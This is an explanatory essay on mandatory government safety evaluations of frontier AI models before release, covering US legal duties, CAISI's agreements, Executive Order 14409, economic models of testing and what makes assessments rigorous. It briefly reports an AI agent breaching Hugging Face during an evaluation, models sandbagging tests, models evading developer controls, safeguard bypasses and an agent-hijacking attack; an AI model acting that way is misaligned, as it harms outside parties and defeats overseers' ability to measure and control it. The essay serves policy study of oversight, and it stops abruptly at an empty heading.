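# Mandatory government safety evaluations of AI models before release, and the incentives of those who evaluate

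## What a mandatory pre-deployment evaluation is, and what governments do now

A pre-deployment evaluation is an assessment of an AI model's dangers made before the developer releases the model to outside users. It is mandatory when the law requires it. The requirements that legislators have proposed would mostly apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, such as the newest systems behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Governments worry chiefly that such a model could help someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon, and some also worry that a model could escape its developer's control. As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires such an evaluation, and US government testers examine new models because the developers let them.

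The most familiar comparison is with drug approval. In the United States, a company must run clinical trials and satisfy the Food and Drug Administration before it sells a new drug. Convergence Analysis, a research group that reviewed the AI rules of the US, the EU, China and the UK in 2024, made this comparison but noted its limits. A drug has a stated use and a dose, whereas two people with different aims and skills can get very different results from the same model, and developers keep changing the product.

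### Developer, evaluator and overseer

Every pre-deployment evaluation involves three roles. The developer builds the model and wants to release it. The evaluator carries out the assessment, and may be a government agency or a private assessor. The overseer is the official or body that can accept the assessment, reject it or act on it. One organisation can fill two of these roles, as when an agency both tests a model and rules on it, or a developer tests its own model. Convergence Analysis observed in 2024 that the leading laboratories, which have a plain conflict of interest, conducted nearly all the meaningful research on safety evaluation. Less obviously, the overseer can also influence the evaluator. An overseer may want something other than the public's safety, and an evaluator who knows this may test differently.

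An early experiment by METR, a research non-profit that designs such tests, shows what an evaluator does. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could gather resources and copy itself without human help. They built four "agents", three on OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude, by connecting each model to a program that gave it a goal and a list of possible actions. The program then carried out the actions the model chose, such as running code or steering a web browser. The agents faced 12 tasks. All four completed the easiest, which was to find a password stored in a file system. A harder task was a phishing attack, in which the agent had to set up a fake website and write a convincing email to trick a university student into giving up login details. None of the agents succeeded, and one researched the wrong person, who had the same name as the target, and produced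 a poor copy of Harvard's login page.

METR's researchers concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate on their own, but warned that larger models, further training or better supporting software could change the result. Those models are now several generations old, so the result can't be applied to current systems. Evaluators still use much the same procedure, however. They pick a harmful act, break it into tasks, give the model tools and count the successes. Someone then has to judge how much the failures prove, since the model may succeed with different tools.

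Tasks like these measure capability, or what a model can do. Alignment evaluations test what a model would do if nobody steered it towards harm. In 2024, Convergence Analysis described them as less developed than capability evaluations.

A duty that applies only before release to outside users does not address harm that occurs while the developer is still training or testing the model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The breach began inside one of OpenAI's own evaluations and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

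### Four duties that go by one name

People who call for "mandatory testing" may have any of four legal duties in mind.

- A duty to test obliges the developer to assess its model for certain dangers, or to pay someone else to do so. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises, contains this duty along with public reports on new models. The developer would not need permission to release.
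- A duty to disclose obliges the developer to publish its test results or hand them to the government. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to require this for the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.
- A duty to give access obliges the developer to let government evaluators use the model before release and run tests of their own. The government no longer has to trust the developer's account, but access alone does not let it delay the release.
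- A duty to obtain approval obliges the developer to wait until the overseer agrees. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, joins access to a form of approval. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to open their models to the National Security Agency (NSA) and would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment.

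Approval differs from the other three duties in what happens if the government does nothing. A developer that needs approval must keep the model off the market, unless the law treats silence as approval. Under the other duties, the developer is free to proceed. A law can still combine those duties with a power to block, meaning legal authority to stop a release based on an assessment. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of very large harm. The government would then have to act, and persuade a court, to stop the release.

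Support for one duty is therefore weak evidence of support for another. In a 2023 survey of experts that Convergence Analysis cites, 98% agreed at least somewhat that laboratories working on artificial general intelligence should conduct pre-deployment risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities and third-party audits. The question was about what laboratories should do, so the answers don't show how many respondents wanted a law, or how many of those would have given an official the power to block a release.

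### The voluntary agreements with CAISI

The main federal tester of AI models in the United States is a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* dates its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the work changed little, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The unit continued to test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

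On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had by then renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan, bringing the total to five developers. Meta is not among them, although Tom's Hardware counted the five as every major frontier laboratory in the country. The agreements provide for testing before public release, assessments afterwards, and joint research. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Testing can take place in classified environments, which is useful when a good test question would draw on secret knowledge.

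CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. The figure appears to include evaluations done after release as well as before, and CAISI did not say how many were of each kind or how often a finding led a developer to change or postpone a model. The total is good evidence that the government can get access to models and evaluate them, but much weaker evidence that these evaluations change what is released to the public.

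Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models in which the safeguards (the training and filters that lead a model to refuse dangerous requests) are reduced or removed. An evaluator who asks a fully safeguarded model for help with a pathogen may see only refusals and learn little about what the model knows. Removing the safeguards lets the evaluator measure the underlying capability, which a malicious user would reach by getting around them. An overseer deciding on a release would want to test both versions, to learn how dangerous the underlying model is and how hard the safeguards are to bypass. If a law gave the government access only to the finished product, evaluators would learn less than they often do under the voluntary agreements.

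CAISI has no power to block a release. Its announcement lists the purposes of the agreements as sharing information, prompting "voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear view of AI capabilities and international competition. An evaluator who finds something alarming can tell the developer and other officials, but the developer decides what happens next and could stop taking part without breaking any law. When the May agreements came out, CAISI also had no permanent legal standing, because Congress had not passed any of the draft bills that would establish it in law.

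Governments can go much further, as US car regulation shows. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The same article says CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. One of its three founding functions was to develop and conduct evaluations of advanced AI. Its early work covered misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards. It too works by agreement with developers and has no power to stop a release.

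### Executive Order 14409

The day before CAISI announced its new agreements, news outlets reported that the White House was considering a mandatory review of models before release because of Anthropic's Mythos model. In April, Anthropic had given Mythos only to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks before it became more widely available. The order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, kept the idea of early government access but made it voluntary.

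Much of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the defence of government computer systems. Section 3, which deals with frontier models, gave a group of agencies, led by the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 60 days to set up a two-part process.

The first part is a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that measures the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, sets the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This term is much narrower than "frontier model" in ordinary use, since it would exclude a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but scored poorly at hacking. The order contains no threshold, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial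 Intelligence* (2026) lists the missing definition among the matters Congress might look into.

The second part is a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. They might be companies that run critical infrastructure, which would use the time to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

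Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still be within the framework. The period comes before release to the trusted partners, which may happen well before release to the public. Some press accounts did not make this clear. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, described access for up to 30 days "before release". In practice, the government may have longer with a model before the public sees it, but the order does not guarantee this. Section 3 also has no provision for what should happen if the tests go badly.

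Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an agency cannot use section 3 as its legal basis for demanding approval. Congress could still create such a requirement by statute, and section 5 leaves the agencies' existing powers intact. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the administration had, by a separate route, required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The federal government can evidently stop a model in some circumstances, but neither CAISI's agreements nor the order's framework gives it the power to do so.

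The same analysis identified three possible gaps in the voluntary design: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria for covered models might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to reveal the risks. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline but kept the details for participating companies. Outsiders have therefore had little chance to judge whether the framework has these gaps. CAISI's role is also unclear, because the order does not name it and gives its parent institute only a consulting role.

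### The position in December 2026

CAISI changed its name again after the president ordered federal agencies in late September to call AI "super intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on October 16 for handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or evaluation. The practices, which are also voluntary, include a risk assessment before a training run or test begins, so they cover the period that a pre-release duty would miss.

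The president and several technology companies signed an accord at the White House in September. Officials met the signatories, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, on December 3 to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire their own external auditors by December 31 to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. None of the milestones the White House announced is a government test of a model before release.

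The midterm elections of November 3 may change this, but have not yet. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), and they take control in January. They are preparing bills that would require independent testing of advanced systems, according to *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (EconoTimes, 2026), which draws on Reuters reporting. Some Republicans also favour compulsory rules for frontier developers. But *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), calls the scope and timing of any new law uncertain. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.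 A federal mandate would therefore need some Republican votes to pass the Senate, and many more in Congress if the president vetoed it.

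## When compulsory testing improves the release decision

Forcing developers to test their models is worthwhile only if it leads to better decisions about which models to release. The argument that it does assumes that a released model can harm people who neither built it nor chose to use it, that the developer does not bear all of that harm, that a test can reveal that a model is dangerous, and that someone who learns the result can and will act on it. If any of these assumptions is false for a particular model, the test takes time and money without improving the release decision.

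### Harm to outsiders, and the developer's share of it

Buyers already have some protection, because a company that expects an AI model to give its staff bad advice will pay less for it or not buy it, and the developer loses revenue. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack planned with the same model has no such influence on the developer. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. The breach of Hugging Face was an externality, since the platform had no part in OpenAI's evaluation. But it happened before release, and one incident isn't enough to estimate how often released models will do serious damage.

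Developers bear part of the harm. They can lose customers, face lawsuits and provoke stricter laws, and some hold back voluntarily. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos as an example of holding back to learn about the risks. But developers may still be too incautious, because a company can't pay out more than it owns and victims may be unable to show which model an attacker used. The rewards for speed are also large. In Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024), the economist Sergio Rebelo pointed to the profits available to whoever releases a novel system first.

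### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose that releasing a model brings $10 billion in benefits but also causes $400 billion in harm if the model is dangerous, and that 2% of such models are dangerous. On average, release is then worth $10 billion minus 2% of $400 billion, or $2 billion. The public gains on average from release only if the probability of danger is below 2.5%, the break-even point at which the expected harm equals the $10 billion benefit.

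Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10% of safe ones (its false-alarm rate). If 20 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, the test flags 16 of them, along with 98 of the 980 safe ones. So 16 of the 114 flagged models are dangerous, or 14.0%, compared with 4 of the 886 that pass, or 0.45%.

| | Share of models | Probability of danger | Value of release to the public | Value of release to a developer that bears 5% of the harm |
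|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | all | 2% | $2bn | $9.6bn |
| Test flags the model | 11.4% | 14.0% | −$46.1bn | $7.2bn |
| Model passes | 88.6% | 0.45% | $8.2bn | $9.9bn |

A flag raises the probability of danger well above 2.5% and a pass lowers it well below, so the best policy is to release the models that pass and hold back the rest. This policy is worth $7.26 billion per model on average, compared with $2 billion if developers release every model untested. Holding back the flagged models avoids $6.4 billion of expected harm and gives up $1.14 billion of expected benefits. Most of the models held back are safe, but the policy is still worthwhile because the harm from one dangerous release is forty times the benefit of a release.

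The same test can change the release decision only if between about 0.3% and 10% of models are dangerous. Below that range, even a flagged model's chance of being dangerous would be under the 2.5% threshold, so releasing it would still be right. Above it, even a model that passed would be too risky to release. The case for a mandate is therefore strongest for models whose safety is seriously in doubt. The calculation also assumes that the error rates are known, which they seldom are in practice.

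The last column of the table shows a developer that receives the full $10 billion but bears only 5% of the harm, or $20 billion if the model is dangerous. A flag lowers this developer's expected value of release from $9.6 billion to $7.2 billion, which is still positive, so it releases the model anyway. A law that only required it to test would add the cost of the test without changing any release decision.

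With these numbers, a developer would hold back a flagged model only if it bore at least about 18% of the harm. Just above that level, a duty to test could be enough. A developer that bore 20% would act on a flag, but the test would be worth only about $140 million to it, while the public would gain $5.26 billion. If the test and the delay cost the developer more than $140 million, it would skip the test unless the law required it. A developer that bore less than 18% would have no reason to run the test or act on its result.

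Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made a similar point in remarks reported in Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. She doubted that anyone would deal with the coming risks unless government changed companies' incentives, both in what they test and in what they do to fix problems. Publishing the results might help a little, since customers would learn that a company had released a flagged model and a court might hold the flag against it, but a power to block release would change incentives more directly.

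According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft federal bill would require independent evaluators who found an "imminent enumerated risk" to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Commerce could then go to court. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

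The potential harm from a flagged model in the illustration would easily be large enough to meet the draft's standard. But the draft also requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent, and a judge would have to decide whether a 14% chance qualified. If the judge required better than even odds, the release would go ahead at an expected loss to the public of $46 billion. Catastrophic harms can justify holding a model back at a far lower probability than a court would ordinarily accept as proof.

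### When the developer and the government disagree about the risk

The example assumed that everyone accepts the figure of 2%, but even leading researchers disagree about the dangers of AI. The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles mention three winners of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the dangers, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton consider such fears overblown. The economists' paper, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, is a mathematical study of the best policy when the harm is uncertain and the government can't observe what the developer believes about it.

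Their model has two periods, a single developer that has already designed an AI system, and N identical households. Each user gains u from the system and expects to suffer harm i from using it. Each additional user also imposes an expected harm e on every household, through fraud or political polarisation, for example. Releasing the system to everyone at once is good for society if

u − i ≥ (N + χ)e

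Here χ is the developer's own exposure to the external harm. It is 0 if the developer feels none of the harm and 1 if it suffers as much as one household. The developer is the only seller and can charge each user u − i, so it releases the system if

u − i ≥ χe

The developer ignores the harm to all N households. It also uses its own estimate of e, which the economists assume is no higher than society's, and neither side can persuade the other. In an extension of the model, users overlook the harm to themselves and pay the full u, which makes the developer's decisions even worse for society.

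In this model, testing means releasing the system to a limited number of users, n, in the first period. The probability of learning something useful is (n/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users at which this is certain and α is between 0 and 1, so the first few users add the most. Anything the developer and the government learn reduces their uncertainty but doesn't remove it. In the second period, the developer can release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

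The usual remedy for an externality is a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax, which makes a company pay for the harm it does to others. If the government charges the tax after the harm occurs, it works perfectly as long as the developer and the government hold the same beliefs. If they don't, an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases the model. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that the developer thinks only 0.2% of models are dangerous. If its model were flagged, it would put the chance that the model is dangerous at 1.6%. Even if it had to pay for all $400 billion of harm, it would expect to pay $6.3 billion and would release the model to gain $10 billion. The government would put the expected harm from that release at $56 billion.

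The government could instead charge the tax in advance, based on its own estimate of the harm. This works for the final release, because the government can take all the revenue from a system it considers harmful, but it fails in the testing period. An optimistic developer thinks full release will probably follow, so it values the information from testing highly and wants to test on too many people. The correct tax would therefore depend on how optimistic each developer is. If the government asked, developers would claim to be more pessimistic than they are, since pessimists would pay less. A single tax rate for everyone generally leads individual developers to run tests of the wrong size.

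Guerreiro and colleagues therefore replace the tax with limits on the number of users, and no other policy does better in their model. In the first stage, the government allows full release if there is little uncertainty about the system's harm. Otherwise it caps the number of users, balancing what it can learn from the test against the harm the test may do. In the second stage, the government uses the results to decide whether to approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The government doesn't need to know what the developer believes, because even the most pessimistic developer in the model wants at least as many users as the cap allows.

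This result depends heavily on two assumptions about the government. First, the economists measure social welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that is too fearful or too relaxed does not count as mistaken in their model. Second, they assume the regulator wants what is best for society. They mention the danger of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, but do not include it in their model.

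Their test also differs from most pre-deployment evaluations because it exposes members of the public to the system, whereas a government laboratory can examine a system before any outside user has it. Laboratory testing avoids harm during the test but may miss problems that appear only in ordinary use. The model directly supports deciding after a limited release, but only indirectly supports deciding after a laboratory evaluation.

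### What liability adds to testing

The first version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), reached a different conclusion. It recommended compulsory testing combined with liability, a legal duty to pay for the harm that a system causes. In its model, the developer decides how novel to make its system, and more novel systems have less predictable effects. Everyone has the same beliefs about the risk, and a test reveals the harm exactly.

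Under these assumptions, approval alone keeps the most harmful systems off the market but doesn't stop developers from taking too much risk in design. A developer keeps the profit from any system that wins approval, and it gives too little weight to the harm that an approved system still does to others. Unlimited liability alone would solve this problem, because the developer would have to pay for all the harm. But if liability is capped at the developer's revenue, the developer has less to fear from a disaster, so it designs systems that are too risky and releases some of them without a test.

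Compulsory testing makes up for much of this weakness. If the test reveals a very large harm before full release, the developer withdraws the system because the payments would consume its revenue. The combination falls short when a system is so close to existing ones that immediate release would be best. Rebelo told Kellogg Insight that testing every trivial change would be like running a new clinical trial because the colour of an aspirin pill had changed. He suggested that the regulator exempt systems close to the state of the art.

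The two-stage policy had replaced this combination by March 2025, when *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) introduced disagreement about the risk and stopped modelling the choice of novelty. The 2026 version also starts with a system that the developer has already designed, so it doesn't refute the earlier finding that approval alone leads to overly risky designs. A government could reasonably use approval to govern the release of a finished model and liability to influence what developers build.

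According to the 2026 version, liability works well when developers know much more than the government about the risks and the two sides largely agree. It works badly when courts can't measure the harm or trace it to a particular model, or when the developer can't pay. In the illustration, a developer that accepts the government's figures would hold back a flagged model only if it stood to pay at least $71 billion after a disaster. A company with less than that to lose would release the model even if the law made it liable for all the harm.

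Some legislators have considered combining the two policies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill, under negotiation in September, that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and a company that breaches it can usually be sued for the resulting harm.

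### Weak rules that reduce safety

A safety rule can make products less safe if it is too weak and applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how, using an economic model of two firms. The upstream firm builds a general-purpose AI model and brings it to a certain level of safety. The downstream firm adapts the model for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer still. Each firm's costs rise with the square of the improvement it makes. The firms share the revenue, which increases with the safety of the finished product.

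In the simplest example, the finished product has a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If the firms split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25. Suppose a law requires the downstream firm to reach 0.49 and sets no requirement for the upstream firm. The upstream firm can then stop spending on safety, because the downstream firm has to reach 0.49 alone or leave the market. The downstream firm does so and barely breaks even, and the product ends up slightly less safe than it was without the law.

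The loss in this case is tiny, but it can be larger. When the firms split revenue equally, any required level between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, by up to a quarter. A requirement of 0.5 or higher can't make the finished product less safe than it was without regulation. Laufer and colleagues prove that in the basic model, some weak requirement will reduce safety whenever both firms receive a share of revenue.

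Regulating both firms avoids the problem. In the same example, a law that requires a safety level of 0.5 from the upstream firm and 1 from the finished product doubles the product's safety, and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. Each firm was willing to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the law gives them that assurance. The higher earnings depend on customers' willingness to pay for safety. Customers might not pay to protect strangers from harm, and the model does not include such harm.

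The model contains no tests or data, and it assumes that firms always comply or leave the market. It is still a good reason to be wary of a mandate that covers only the hospitals, banks and software companies that adapt frontier models, because the frontier developer might respond by doing less safety work.

### Delay, competition and models beyond the law's reach

Testing takes time, during which the public goes without a useful model. Some also argue that developers discover a model's risks by releasing it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in a 2025 interview that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". Economic theory partly supports him. Guerreiro and colleagues summarise work by Joshua Gans, who found that learning from use can justify faster adoption if society can reverse it. But Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman found a reason to wait when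 knowledge about disasters arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

A limited release is a partial answer to Altman, because it allows learning from real use while exposing fewer people. The value of the test also has to exceed the cost of waiting. Suppose the $10 billion in the illustration arrives evenly over a year, after which a newer model takes over. A month's delay for testing would then cost about $0.7 billion per model, and testing would remain worthwhile for delays of up to about seven months. The acceptable delay would be shorter if the test were less accurate or the class of models less dangerous, and a review with no deadline could easily cost more than it saved.

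Under a voluntary agreement, a developer that waits for testing may lose customers to a rival that never signed. A mandate makes both wait, so competition is a better argument against voluntary testing than against a mandate. Compliance costs are a harder objection to answer. A large company can absorb them more easily than a new one, and Guerreiro and colleagues warn that high costs could stifle innovation. Restricting the requirement to frontier models spares most small companies, but not a start-up trying to reach the frontier.

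Competition can also affect what the government learns. Guerreiro and colleagues describe a study by Steven Callander and Hongyi Li in which firms know more than the regulator about a technology's effects. As competition increases, the regulator has more difficulty getting reliable information from the firms, so it becomes less likely to approve beneficial innovations. An evaluator with access to the model would depend less on what the developers chose to report.

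The most serious objection concerns models that the law can't reach. A US mandate could apply to a foreign company that sells access to its model in the United States, but it could do little about a model whose weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can be downloaded from another country. In the 2023 version of their paper, Guerreiro and colleagues concluded that national regulators can manage on their own when the harm stays within their borders. When it spreads across borders, governments generally have to cooperate, which is harder if some of them have aims other than their people's welfare.

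Downloadable models also can't be recalled once other people have copies of the weights. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can switch off access, as Anthropic did for nearly three weeks, according to CNA, when Washington ordered it to. In the 2026 model, a release that can't be undone leaves no second stage, so the government must approve or forbid the system based on what it knows at the start. Testing before publication is therefore more valuable for such releases when the developer is within the law's reach.

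A domestic mandate can still be justified when foreign models exist, depending on how often another model would cause the same harm anyway. In the illustration, testing remains worthwhile unless this would happen in more than about 82% of the cases in which the government held back a dangerous model. If foreign and downloadable models are some months behind the one held back, the delay also gives likely targets time to strengthen their defences. But if an equally capable model is already free to download, holding back the domestic one gives up its benefits and prevents little harm.

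## What makes an assessment rigorous

The worked example assumed a test that flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. These two figures, the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, measure the rigour of an assessment. An overseer needs to know both, because an evaluator who flagged every model would have a sensitivity of 100%, yet the overseer would learn nothing from the result.

Changing a safety test's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. Suppose an evaluator flags any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks. Lowering the threshold to a quarter would catch more dangerous models but also hold back more safe ones. The evaluator would be more cautious but no more rigorous. To reduce one error without increasing the other, the evaluator needs better evidence about each model.

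A longer, more expensive or better documented test doesn't necessarily produce better evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the same simulated network attack with several models. A full run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. This difference in cost doesn't affect how accurately AISI measured either model.

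Evaluators can rarely calculate the error rates of a real test, because nobody knows for certain which models are dangerous. They can measure errors in an auditing game, in which one team prepares models with a hidden fault and another team tries to find them. The organisers know which models have the fault, so they can count the mistakes. AISI used such a game in 2025 to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. For most tests of dangerous capabilities, though, evaluators have to judge rigour indirectly, by looking for things that cause errors.

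### Access to the model and the company

Like CAISI, AISI often tests models with their safeguards off, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. In a July 2026 evaluation, it disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, to measure what OpenAI calls the model's underlying capability.

An overseer who treated such a test as a measure of the public product would get many false alarms. A separate test of the safeguards may also miss things. Sexton (2026) reports in *Check Before Launch* that another company found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June, and that the officials it alerted had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations.

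Some facts that matter to an overseer don't appear in a model's answers. A model may pass every test while its developer stores the weights carelessly or lets staff use an unreleased version without supervision. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that outside auditors should examine the whole company. They want auditors to interview staff and to see model internals, training processes, and records of how the company uses its computing power and makes decisions. To protect trade secrets, a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

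Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, as a starting point for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 2 requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company's risks more broadly.

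The authors say that Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so a law passed now could not realistically require an audit that would expose a determined and skilful deception. They also want every finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change, because a developer may alter its model within days of an audit. These are proposals, and the authors have not measured how much each level would reduce errors. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI models and would probably have a larger role under such a system.

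### Drawing out what a model can do

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. It includes writing good instructions, supplying suitable tools and trying again after a failure. If evaluators do this badly, a dangerous model will look harmless.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, shows how much extra effort can matter. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in the product but at first thought other protections would stop attackers from using them. On further analysis, the team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. CAISI was testing the security of a released product rather than assessing a new model's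 dangers, but in either kind of work, an evaluator who stops early may report that a serious problem is harmless.

The result of an assessment also depends on how much computing power the model can use. Models work through tasks by producing tokens, which are short pieces of text, and evaluators usually limit the number. For one set of hacking tasks, AISI set the limit at 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* acknowledges that this understates what current models can do. GPT-5.5 failed at least one attempt at one of the six longest tasks under the limit, but solved that task on every attempt when the limit was removed. A limit that suits the study of long-term trends can be badly wrong for a release decision, because a well-funded attacker would not keep to it.

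An evaluator can also miss a danger by making too few attempts. The table shows what would happen if a model had a fixed chance of completing an attack on each attempt and the attempts were independent.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance that ten test runs all fail | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 63% |
| 5% | 60% | 99% |
| 20% | 11% | over 99.9% |

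Ten failed runs are weak evidence that a model is safe, because a model that succeeds in one of every 20 attempts on average would fail all ten more often than not. At $85 a run, an attacker could make 100 attempts for $8,500 and would almost certainly succeed at least once. A real target might notice the early failures and shut the attacker out, but the attacker could also try 100 different targets.

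### Realistic tasks and the Mythos Preview evaluation

AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its limited release in April 2026, using two kinds of task. In capture-the-flag challenges, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had completed before April 2025. But these challenges test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack combines many.

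The other kind of task was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model tries to take over. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit.

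AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, because the range had no staff trying to stop the attack and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The model failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure was poor evidence that it couldn't attack industrial systems.

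A few weeks later, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck could account for the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones", but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before. An evaluator who tests an early version may underestimate the one the developer releases, so a mandate needs to specify which version the evaluator receives.

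The results did not settle whether Anthropic should release the model. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports sceptics' argument that the alarm over Mythos was exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests and its launch caused no catastrophe. This is some evidence that a high score can be a false alarm, though a few months without a catastrophe could also mean that the safeguards worked or that attackers were slow to adapt.

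### Zero Energy

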